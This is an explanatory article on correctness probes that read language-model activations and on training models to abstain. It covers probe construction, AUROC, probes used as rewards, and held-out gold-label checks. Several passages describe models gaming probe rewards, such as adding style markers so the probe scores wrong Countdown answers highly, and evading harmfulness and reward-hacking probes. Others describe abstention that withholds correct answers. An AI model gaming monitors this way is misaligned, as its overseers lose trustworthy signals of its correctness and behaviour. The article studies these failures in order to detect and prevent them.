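# Telling a decoupled correctness probe from a model that has learned its limits

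## What does it mean for a probe to say that a model knows its limits?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer to a question is right. Researchers first built probes to find out what each layer of a network encodes, and now also use them in training. For example, a probe that flags likely errors can help teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer. If the probe's readings indicate better abstention after training, the model may have become better at separating what it knows from what it does not. But the probe may also have stopped tracking the accuracy of the answers, or may have tracked something else all along. The probe's readings look the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the probe.

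*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, answered 1892 when asked what year A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was born. The correct year is 1882. When asked the same question about a Victoria of the German royal family, who was born in 1840, the model replied that it did not know. This abstention was good if the model would otherwise have given a wrong year, but if it would have answered 1840, the user lost a correct answer. One way to find out is to tell the model to guess and then grade this forced answer against a gold label, a verdict from a source independent of the probe, such as an exact checker or a verified reference answer.

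A single forced answer is a rough measure of knowledge, because a model can make a lucky guess or miss an answer it could have given on another try. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) acknowledges that "not generated" differs from "not known" and uses a practical substitute. It samples several answers to each question, has a judge model compare each with the gold answer, and averages the verdicts. A model that is right in three samples out of five gets a knowledge score of 0.6. In this literature, "knowing" usually means something like this rate of correct answers under a given prompt.

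### Building a correctness probe

A language model processes text in layers, and at every token (word fragment) each layer produces a list of numbers called hidden activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per list. At the last token of a question, before the model has produced any of its answer, it has 29 such lists, one for the input and one per layer. Each list is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and a probe tests whether some direction in that space correlates with right answers.

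To build one, the researcher puts a large set of questions to the model, stores the activations h for each question, samples an answer and grades it: y = 1 for right, y = 0 for wrong. A logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b such that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

comes as close as possible to the grades. The output p is the probe score, the probability of correctness that the probe assigns. If w·h + b is 2, the score is about 0.88; at −2 it is about 0.12; at 0 it is exactly 0.5. The points where the sum is 0 form a flat boundary, the hyperplane, with predicted successes on one side and predicted errors on the other. Since 2,048 weights can fit a good deal of accident, the researcher tests the finished probe on questions that it did not see during fitting.

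*LUMOS* (2026) reads the activations after the answer as well as after the question, fits one logistic regression per layer and keeps the layer that does best on a development set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler probe. They averaged the activations for the questions the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction. About 160 graded questions were enough for robust performance, and 2,560 matched the performance of the full set of 48,540.

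The usual yardstick for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Google explains it in its developer documentation as a ranking probability: the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positives are right answers. Take five answers that Mistral 7B Instruct gave to birth-year questions, with scores invented for the illustration:

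| Person | Model's answer | Gold label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 1879 | right | 0.95 |
| Charles Darwin | 1809 | right | 0.90 |
| A. A. Milne | 1892 | wrong | 0.80 |
| Jim Carter (actor) | 1948 | right | 0.35 |
| Yokozuna (wrestler) | 1972 | wrong | 0.20 |

Three right and two wrong answers make six right-wrong pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except Carter against Milne, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. But a score of 0.95 would become 0.475 and fall on the "error" side of a threshold at 0.5. A probe can therefore rank answers well and still give misleading probabilities.

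A probe's AUROC on one set of questions also doesn't carry over to another. Across six models, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes reached 0.73 to 0.83 on held-out trivia questions, but 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

### From probe score to training signal

Abstention training doesn't require a probe. In R-Tuning, researchers ask the model a set of questions, replace the target answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and fine-tune the model on the result. Researchers use a probe when they want a signal that is cleaner or easier to obtain than one graded answer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways earlier work used a probe score in training: as a label, a reward, and a term in the loss.

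*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a correctness probe to make training labels. In its method, GeoDe, the initial model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a logistic probe learns to separate the ones it got right from the ones it got wrong. An and colleagues then apply the probe to the remaining questions, roughly 77,000, and compute each one's distance from the hyperplane, which is |w·h + b| divided by the length of w. They treat this distance as confidence and keep only the farthest 25%. They argue that lucky guesses and formatting failures mix known with unknown questions near the boundary, and the probe's AUROC fell below 0.6 on the tenth of the data closest to it. Kept questions on the "success" side have their reference answer as the training target, and those on the "error" side have "I don't know". The model then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on these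 targets. It never has access to the probe, but the probe's labels determine which questions it learns to decline. If the probe places a question that the model could have answered far on the "error" side, the model learns to decline it.

A score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce hallucination in long answers, so its probes judge factual claims and repairs to them, not whole answers. When a probe flags a claim as doubtful, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it, and further probes score the retraction or correction. All these probes learned to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, an expensive grader that could check the claims with web search. Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from the original model's activations,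 not those of the model being trained, so the model being trained could influence its reward only through the text it wrote.

The reward can also be computed without a probe. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. They reward the model for calling an answer "sure" if its group has at least five members and "unsure", which counts as abstaining, if it has fewer. A model could earn this reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and calling it sure, so they added a separate reward for accuracy.

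In the third arrangement the probe becomes part of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, not for correctness. For a single probe, each token of the model's output contributes

max(0, 1 + z), where z = w·h + b and a positive z indicates the unwanted property.

A token at z = 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and a token at z = −1 or below adds nothing. The total loss is the average of these penalties plus β times a second term, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless text. This training backpropagates through the probe into the model's weights, so it acts directly on the activations the probe reads. Fine-tuning on probe-made labels also changes those activations, but only as a side effect of teaching different answers.

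### What probe-measured abstention measures

After any such training, someone has to check whether abstention improved. An and colleagues did this by comparing their model's answers with reference answers, but that is not always practical. Prasad and colleagues estimated that their probe reward cost about one ninetieth as much as their grader, so researchers may be tempted to use the probe for this check too.

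We call the result probe-measured abstention, meaning the share of questions on which the model either abstains when the probe predicts an error (a score below 0.5, say) or answers when it predicts success. This definition does not use gold labels, so it can reward the wrong choice. The model answered the Milne question incorrectly, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list its answer among the wrong answers with the highest probe scores. A model that learned to abstain there would avoid an error but lose a point of probe-measured abstention. On the Jim Carter question, the model's correct answer received one of the lowest scores, so a model would earn a point for withholding it.

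Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. The probe predicts an error on 40, and the model abstains on exactly those. The first column below shows the case where the probe is perfectly accurate, and the second shows the case where its predictions are unrelated to correctness.

| | Accurate probe | Probe at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained, forced answer wrong | 40 | 16 |
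| Abstained, forced answer right | 0 | 24 |
| Answered, right | 60 | 36 |
| Answered, wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Probe-measured abstention | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions that the gold labels support | 100% | 52% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 100% | 60% |

Both models get a perfect score on the probe. The second gains nothing from abstaining, because it is right on 60% of the questions it answers, the same share it would get right if it answered all of them.

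Let A be the probe-measured abstention, the share of questions on which the model's decision follows the probe. Let c be the probe's accuracy on the trained model's forced answers, and G the share of decisions that are right according to the gold labels. A decision is right if the model follows the probe when the probe is right or departs from it when the probe is wrong, so G can differ from c by at most 1 − A. If the model follows the probe on 95% of questions and the probe is 75% accurate, between 70% and 80% of the decisions are right. As A approaches 1, G approaches c, which cannot be computed without gold labels.

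### Four explanations of a better score

Probe-measured abstention might rise from 70% before training to 90% after it. The welcome explanation is better discrimination, meaning that abstention now better separates the questions the model would get wrong from those it would get right. In that case, the model declines to answer where it would have given a false year, and still gives the correct year for Darwin.

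The model may instead have become more cautious, abstaining more readily on every question. On hard questions, that alone raises the score. Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of the models that An and colleagues trained, initially answered only 6.8% of questions correctly in SimpleQA, a set written to be difficult. Even with a flawless probe, a model that said "I don't know" to every SimpleQA question would be scored as making the right decision 93% of the time. On the TriviaQA validation questions, where the same model started at about 66%, refusing every question would score 34%, so whether caution looks like self-knowledge depends on the questions.

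The third possibility is that the probe has decoupled, meaning that its scores are no longer related to gold-label correctness after training. Fine-tuning changes how the model encodes information, so the probe's weights w, which once picked out right answers, may now pick out something else. The risk is greatest for a probe reused unchanged from before fine-tuning. The model's decisions and the probe's scores can still agree even when neither is related to correctness any longer.

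A probe can decouple from correctness only if it once read correctness, and it may never have done so. Kazei describes a test set that mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. In such a set, a mention of 2025 predicts failure very well, so a probe can score highly by detecting the date. More generally, a question's wording reveals a lot about its difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on question embeddings from a separate model, without access to the activations, and on trivia it beat their probe for five of the six models. On new subjects the probe usually did better, which suggests that it had picked up more than wording. In Kazei's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved the prediction of correctness by just 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline built from question features, which was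 within the variation between test folds. In Llama 3.2 3B, on balanced samples from two other question sets, the gain was 21 to 25 points.

A probe meant to detect correctness may also learn to detect abstention. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that "I don't know" replies fall at the low extreme of their probe's scale, and take this as a sign that the probe captures confidence. That may be right, but they counted those replies as wrong answers when they fitted the probe, so it could have learned to recognize upcoming abstentions. Such a probe would agree with the model's abstentions partly because of how it was trained, whether or not the model was right to abstain. Requiring the model to answer every question, and fitting the probe to the grades of those answers, would remove the ambiguity.

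A single training run could plausibly involve all four explanations. For example, a probe might respond to both real confidence and dates. A model trained on its labels learns to decline some questions it would have got wrong, which is better discrimination. It also learns to decline recent topics altogether, including questions it could have answered, and if recent topics are common, it abstains more often overall. The fine-tuning also shifts the activations, which makes the probe less accurate. The rise from 70% to 90% then combines several changes, of which only the better discrimination was the aim of the training.

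## How can the probe's score rise while accuracy falls?

Training that uses the probe score as a reward or loss term pushes the score up whether or not the answers improve. The average score can rise because the model writes different answers or because it encodes the same answers differently, and neither change depends on gold labels.

### Two routes to a higher score

Let θ stand for the model's weights, π(y) for the probability that the model writes answer y to a question, h(y) for the activations that the probe reads, and s for the probe score. Both π and h depend on θ. If the score is the only target, training maximizes its average,

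J = E[s(h(y))] = Σ π(y) · s(h(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A small change in θ alters both factors of each product. The gradient, which is the direction of change in θ that raises J fastest, therefore has two terms:

∇J = E[s(h(y)) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(h(y))].

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula for any average in which the same parameters affect both which outcomes are sampled and how they score. The left-hand term is the text route. It holds the scores fixed and makes high-scoring answers more probable, which changes what the model writes. The right-hand term is the activation route, which holds the answers fixed and changes the activations behind them. For a logistic probe, this term is the average of s(1 − s) · ∇(w·h), which pushes the activations along the probe's direction w.

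Suppose the model answers the question about A. A. Milne's birth year with 1892 (wrong) half the time and 1882 (right) the other half, and the probe scores those answers 0.80 and 0.60. The average score is 0.70. If the model learns to write 1892 nine times out of ten, the average rises to 0.78 while accuracy on the question drops from 50% to 10%. If the model instead keeps its answers but encodes them so that both score 0.90, the average rises to 0.90 and accuracy stays at 50%.

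Training methods differ in which routes they open. The probe loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* follows the activation route, because it treats the written answers as fixed. With frozen harmfulness probes, the activations crossed the probes' boundary but the harmful behaviour remained. Reinforcement learning normally treats the reward as just a number attached to a finished answer, so its updates follow the text route. Prasad and colleagues closed the activation route completely by computing their reward on a fixed copy of the original model. Fine-tuning on probe-made labels uses neither route, since the model imitates fixed targets and the scores of its own outputs never enter the update.

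A fixed copy therefore removes one way to raise the score without raising accuracy. The text route is enough on its own.

### A marker that goes with right answers

Suppose that 80% of a model's right answers contain a certain phrase, such as "let me check", and only 20% of its wrong answers do. The probe scores an answer 1 if it contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one scores higher with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two tie with probability 0.32, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If accuracy is 60%, the phrase appears in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of all answers, so the mean score is 0.56.

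Now let training add the marker to more and more answers without changing anything else:

| | Before training | Halfway | Marker in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the marker | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong answers with the marker | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean probe score | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy stays at 60% here by assumption. Once every answer has the marker, the mean score is 1.00 and the AUROC is 0.50 at any accuracy, because a constant score can't rank answers. A better calibrated probe would not help, because it would still score answers with the marker higher, at about 0.86 compared with about 0.27 for the others. Its mean score would start at 0.60, matching the model's accuracy, and rise to 0.86. Using a fixed copy of the model would not help either, because the marker is in the text.

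Abstention measured by the probe would also look perfect. The probe now predicts success on every question, so a model that answers everything always agrees with it, even though 40% of the answers are wrong. Rewarding agreement with the probe could also push a model to drop the marker everywhere and always abstain, because it would then agree with the probe just as fully.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation of why training might add a marker instead of improving the answers. The explanation concerns a related kind of training, in which a model's reward depends on the majority vote among its own answers. A weight change that affects all answers in the same way, such as a change of format, increases reward on every problem at once, while a change that helps with one problem increases reward only on that problem. The same reasoning should apply to a probe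 that responds to style, since one habit of phrasing raises the score on all questions.

The shortcut can also be consistency with earlier text. *PAIR* (2026) examined correctness probes for models that carry out tasks over several turns, on a test set where the earlier text contains an error. Some continuations were consistent with the error and therefore wrong, while others repaired it. All three probes on hidden activations had an AUROC at or below 0.5, because they ranked the consistent mistakes above the repairs. Using such a probe as a reward would penalize the model for correcting itself.

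### Goodhart's law and noisy measures

The general name for this failure is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the law and studies an older form of the problem in reward models, which are networks that learn to predict human preferences. As a language model was optimized against a reward model, the language model's quality, measured by a fixed gold standard, first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

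An inaccurate measure doesn't have to cause such a fall. Suppose that a score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of quality. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain is real. If it varies three times as much, a quarter is. The fraction is never negative, so random error in a probe makes the gains smaller than they look but can't by itself turn them into losses.

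*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, lists this as regressional Goodhart, alongside extremal, causal and adversarial forms. The style marker is a causal case, because the phrase occurs with right answers but adding it doesn't make an answer right. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range where the correlation held. A probe's AUROC of 0.98 applies to the answers it was tested on, and training with the probe as a reward soon leads the model to produce a different kind of answer.

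### Training on a probe reward in Countdown

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a probe reward on Countdown arithmetic. The task has an exact checker, so they could track both the probe's score and the model's accuracy during training. The model receives three or four small integers and a target, and has to write an equation that uses each integer exactly once and reaches the target. For example, it can make 62 from 97, 11 and 46 as 97 − 46 + 11. The checker gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if there is no readable answer. The probe predicted whether the arithmetic would be right, and the training did not include abstention. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated some of the probe measurements on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but ran the probe-reward training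 only on the smaller model.

The starting point was a version of the model that another developer had fine-tuned on the task. After 100 steps of training with the checker as the reward, its accuracy on a small test of 50 problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. The probe, fitted after this training, was a logistic regression on the layer 16 activations at the token that closes the model's written reasoning, just before its first answer. On 406 problems outside the model's training pool, with separate problems for fitting and testing, the probe's AUROC was about 0.98.

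This probe worked very well for sorting finished answers. Using it to pick the highest-scoring of 16 attempts at each problem raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When Yeung and Ramaswamy kept only answers that scored above 0.86, accuracy on those answers reached 98%, and coverage (the share of questions that receive an answer) fell to about 50%.

They then trained for another 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward. The training method, RLOO, samples several solutions to a problem, compares each solution's reward with the average of the others, and makes the solutions above that average more likely. The checker still graded the answers, but its grades did not affect training. Run A started from the checker-trained model, whose answers they had used to fit the probe. Run B started from the earlier fine-tuned model.

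| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: checker | Run B: probe score | Run B: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy call the checker figures accuracy, but these are probably average checker scores, in which a readable wrong answer counts for 0.1. In a separate evaluation that graded the first answer in each output strictly as right or wrong, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% in run B. A model that is right 7.3% of the time and otherwise writes readable wrong equations has an average checker score of 0.166, which is run B's final figure. Accuracy therefore fell somewhat more than the table suggests.

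In run A, the probe score and the checker's figure diverged late. At step 20 both were above their starting values, though the checker's figure only barely, so a researcher who stopped there would have seen no problem. By step 40 the probe score had risen by 0.235 and the checker's figure had fallen by 0.044. Over the next 20 steps the probe score rose sharply to 0.947 while the checker's figure dropped to 0.385. A penalty for departing from the starting model, with a small coefficient of 0.001, was active throughout but did not prevent this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

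In Run B, about three quarters of the rise in the probe score and four fifths of the fall in the checker's figure came in the first 20 steps. The checker's figure rose from 0.190 to 0.215 between steps 20 and 40 before falling again, although Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the decline as monotonic.

They describe the probe as in-distribution at the start of run A and cross-distribution at the start of run B. Run B's probe did overestimate from the start, with a mean of 0.471 against a checker figure of 0.298. But they report that probes transferred between the two starting models with an AUROC of at least 0.95, so the probe could probably still rank run B's first answers well. The difference in timing may have more to do with the models, but it's hard to tell with only one run from each.

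Experiments with other internal signals suggest that the starting model could matter. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for confidence, or for agreeing with the majority of their own sampled answers, without using gold labels. Performance rose and then fell with every method. The paper attributes this to sharpening, in which training strengthens the answers the model already prefers. If 9 of 16 samples give the same wrong number, rewarding the majority answer reinforces that number until all 16 samples give it. The reward is then at its maximum, but the answer is still wrong. The timing of the collapse depended on the initial model, especially how well its confidence matched correctness, and not on engineering choices. Run B's starting model was right about half as often as run A's, so an earlier collapse in run B would be consistent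 with this finding, although none of the paper's rewards came from a probe.

### What the model learned to write

After run B, the model opened its reasoning with "Let me analyze this step by step" and a numbered list. For the target 62, it gave (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. Asked to reach 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84.

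Yeung and Ramaswamy measured the change by counting seven kinds of marker in the written reasoning: "let me", "step by step", "therefore", "the answer is", words of verification such as "verified" or "perfect", numbered steps, and sequences such as "first … then". They applied the count to 8,000 outputs from each of two models:

| | Checker-trained model | Run B, final model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.7% | 7.7% |
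| Mean number of markers (0 to 7) | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Outputs with three or more markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs with three or more markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation of markers with correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

This closely resembles the invented example, with markers that once accompanied correct answers now appearing in every output. But the left-hand column describes the model whose answers were used to fit the probe, and run B started from a different model. Without a marker count for that starting model, the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from the probe reward.

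The markers also can't be all that the probe read. A correlation of 0.32 means that the marker count accounted for about a tenth of the variation in correctness, far too little for an AUROC of 0.98. So the probe must have used better information as well, and it still gave high scores to wrong answers. A linear probe allows this because it adds up its evidence. Suppose that

z = 5c + m − 4,

where c is 1 if the activations indicate sound arithmetic and 0 if they don't, and m is the number of markers. With two markers, a sound solution has z = 3 and a score of 0.95, and an unsound one has z = −2 and a score of 0.12. As long as most answers contain about two markers, the probe separates right from wrong almost perfectly. An unsound solution with seven markers also has z = 3 and a score of 0.95. The weights are invented, but they show how a very accurate probe can still be easy to satisfy with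 style.

The marker analysis doesn't cover run A. Yeung and Ramaswamy write that run A's model learned to ramble, giving many answers to the same problem, while run B's learned to commit to one. The rambling can't have raised the score directly, because the probe read the activations at the end of the reasoning, before the first answer, and in this kind of model later text doesn't alter earlier activations. In their appendix, they also trace the multiple answers to a fault in the evaluation software, and note that in the training code they examined, every sampled output stopped after one answer.

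Longer reasoning is another possible explanation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports early experiments with logistic probes that read the last token or an average over all tokens. These probes were meant to detect reward hacking, not wrong answers, and they were easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe also reads a single token, but they don't report how the length of the reasoning changed.

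It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy blame the policy's "gradient access" to the probe, which suggests the activation route, but no gradient passed through the probe in their training. The model received the reward as a number, and its updates followed the text route. However, they computed that number on a copy of the model reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, so the weight changes could also shift the activations behind a given text. A later steering test on run A's final model gives some evidence that they did. Scoring the final outputs on the original model would help separate the two effects. If the outputs still scored 0.99 there, the text alone would account for the rise.

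Yeung and Ramaswamy also don't report AUROC on the collapsed models, either for the old probe or for one refitted to them. In run B, the mean score was 0.990, so at most 2% of answers could have scored below 0.5. The probe therefore predicted success on almost every answer, although the model was right only about 7% of the time. The scores had become useless as probabilities, but the AUROC would still be perfect if the few right answers scored 0.999 and the wrong ones 0.989. The collapsed models may also still encode correctness in a direction that the old probe doesn't measure.

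The probe-reward runs show that a probe with an AUROC of about 0.98 can fail badly as a reward. They don't show how often this happens, because they were not repeated with a larger model, another task or another training algorithm.

### Keeping the checker in the reward

Two other versions of the training kept the checker in the reward, and neither collapsed. In one, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe score by the checker's grade. A wrong answer with a perfect probe score then gets at most 0.1, while a right answer with a probe score of 0.5 gets 0.5, so style can no longer make up for bad arithmetic. After 100 steps from run B's starting point, the model's first answers were right 61.1% of the time on 500 new problems, against 58.3% for a model trained on the checker alone. That gain is uncertain, because it was statistically significant when they pooled all 8,000 outputs (16 per problem)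 but not when they counted one output per problem (p ≈ 0.18).

The protection is slightly incomplete because a right answer with a probe score of 0.05 earns 0.05, less than a readable wrong answer can earn with a score of 1. A checker that gave 0 to every wrong answer would fix this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, similarly recommends rewarding desirable behaviours only when the answer is correct. In its example, the model earned separate rewards for these behaviours, and the total kept rising while accuracy fell.

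In the other version, the checker alone set the reward, and the probe chose which attempts the model learned from. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to the update. A wrong solution full of markers could be one of the four, but the checker would still give it a low reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not clearly different from 58.3%. But the probe did change how the model answered, reducing the average number of answers per output from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the new style as committing early and getting it right, but an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of the outputs contained no answer.

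They also propose a version that they never ran. Ordinary RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other solutions from each solution's reward, and they would subtract the average probe score of the other solutions instead. If b is that average, its expected contribution to the gradient is

E[b · ∇log π(y)] = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0,

because b doesn't depend on the solution y in question and the probabilities always sum to 1. Schulman and colleagues use the same fact to reduce the noise in gradient estimates. The probe could make training steadier or less steady, but the model would gain nothing by raising its score.

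In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiments, a wrong answer could earn nearly the full reward in the two runs that collapsed, while the checker kept the reward for wrong answers low in the two versions that didn't. This explanation fits the results and is simpler than their conclusion that less gradient signal from the probe leads to a better outcome. But both successful versions needed an exact grade for every answer during training, and researchers often use a probe because grading every answer exactly is too expensive.

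## What must a held-out gold-label check contain?

Training on exact grades can take tens of thousands of them, but a check on the trained model needs only a few hundred to a few thousand. It has four steps:

1. Collect new questions that share no facts or entities with those used to fit the probe or train the model.
2. Put each question to the trained model twice, first as a user would, to see whether it abstains, and then with an instruction to answer, to get the forced answer.
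3. Grade all the forced answers, including those to questions on which the model abstained, with a source that did not label the probe's data.
4. Compare the probe scores with the grades, using AUROC, calibration and the Brier score.

A probe that reads the end of the question produces its score in the first run, before the model answers or declines. The check should compare this score with the grade, because the instruction to guess changes the prompt and may also change the activations. A probe that reads the finished answer has no answer to read when the model abstains, so its score must come from the forced run.

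### Choosing new questions

A random split of one question set is often not enough. Suppose training taught the model to say "I don't know" when asked for A. A. Milne's birth year, and a test question asks how old Milne was when *Winnie-the-Pooh* appeared. The answer depends on the same fact, so the model may decline only because it learned to decline questions about Milne. To prevent this, the researcher can group the questions by subject and put each group entirely on one side of the split. Grouping by every name mentioned would be too broad, since a common name like France would link many unrelated questions.

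A second question set from another source is also worth including. An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with R-Tuning on Pararel, a set of questions about factual relations. On their combined measure of answering and abstaining, the model scored 79.0 out of 100 on held-out Pararel questions but 49.5 on TriviaQA, a drop that a check on Pararel alone would have missed.

The test questions also stop being new once someone has used them to choose a layer, a threshold or a training checkpoint.

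### Grading the questions the model declined

The check must include the questions that the model declined, because grading only the ones it answered would miss any right answers it withheld. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 540 right. The probe scored each of the 600 answered questions 0.9 and each of the 400 declined questions 0.3. The table shows two possible results of forcing the model to answer those 400.

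| | Few right answers withheld | Many right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions, right | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Declined questions, forced answer right | 120 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| AUROC on answered questions only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC on all questions | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The results for answered questions are identical in both columns. AUROC on these questions is 0.50 even where the probe is informative, because abstention has removed all the low scores, leaving none to rank against the high ones. Only the forced answers show whether the probe is informative.

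Accuracy on the problems a model answers can hide a large drop in correct answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave general-purpose models logic problems whose answer was always either true or false. On one set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.4% right when those were the only options. With "Unknown" as a third option, it declined 42.4% of the problems and got 53.0% of the whole set right. Its accuracy on the problems it answered rose from 78.4% to 92%, while its number of correct answers fell by about a third.

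In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models that search Wikipedia to answer questions, and rewarded them for declining when they were likely to fail. Their "precision" is accuracy on only the questions the model answered. In their best run, precision rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The model declined 19.2% of the questions, and we can't know how many of those it would now have got right without making it answer them.

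### How much a forced answer reveals

*Beyond Confidence* (2026), for example, tests models in a forced condition, with no option to abstain, alongside four conditions that allow it. But abstention training may have taught the model to decline even when told to guess. The evaluation software can also count answers as refusals. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of refusal keywords. Under that rule, "I don't know for certain, but 1882" is a refusal, though in a forced run it should count as an answer.

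If the model still refuses some questions when pushed to answer, the share of declined questions it could have answered correctly can only be given as a range. Suppose it declined 400 questions, and pushing it to answer them produced 100 right answers, 260 wrong ones and 40 further refusals. The share is then between 25% and 35%.

An and Xu's "sure" or "unsure" format avoids the second run because the model gives an answer to grade even when it abstains. In one of their examples, a comparison model answered a question about Coca-Cola's juice brand ten times and marked five of its six correct answers "unsure". The format works only if the researcher trains the model to answer first, and it does not show what a model trained to say "I don't know" straight away would have answered.

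A wrong forced answer is ambiguous too. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) points out that the model may be concealing knowledge it has or may never have had that knowledge. Training can also make a fact temporarily inaccessible. In a controlled experiment on factual recall, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) fine-tuned a model on new facts only. The model's recall of old facts collapsed, came back as training continued, and then declined more slowly. The old facts must have survived the collapse, since the model never saw them again. Nobody has shown that abstention training causes a similar dip, but if it does, a check at a single checkpoint could misclassify the dip as ignorance.

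The distinction may not matter to the user. If the trained model can't produce the right year when told to answer, its abstention did not deprive the user of a right answer, even if the model still stores the fact. The distinction matters more for the claim that the model has learned its limits, because a model that has lost access to facts and then declines to state them has not become better at judging what it can answer. Running the initial model on the same questions shows which right answers disappeared during training.

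Several remedies make forced answers more informative:

The check must sample several answers per question. With ten answers, counting a fact as known if any of them is right would be too generous. A model that doesn't know the fact but has a 10% chance of guessing it each time would pass 65% of the time. Requiring at least five right answers would cut this to about 0.2%.

**Varied prompts.** Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether a base model knew the claims in its planned training data. For each claim, another model wrote five differently worded questions, and the base model answered each one twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. The limit on contradictions helps exclude lucky guesses. A model guessing with a 10% success rate would meet the first condition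 about a quarter of the time, but would almost never meet the second if its wrong guesses all contradicted the claim. The same test would suit questions a model declines to answer.

**Multiple choice.** A model that can't recall 1882 may still pick it out of four years. This is a weaker kind of knowledge, and guessing inflates the result. If the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options, and its accuracy is a, the share that it knows is

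(k·a − 1) / (k − 1).

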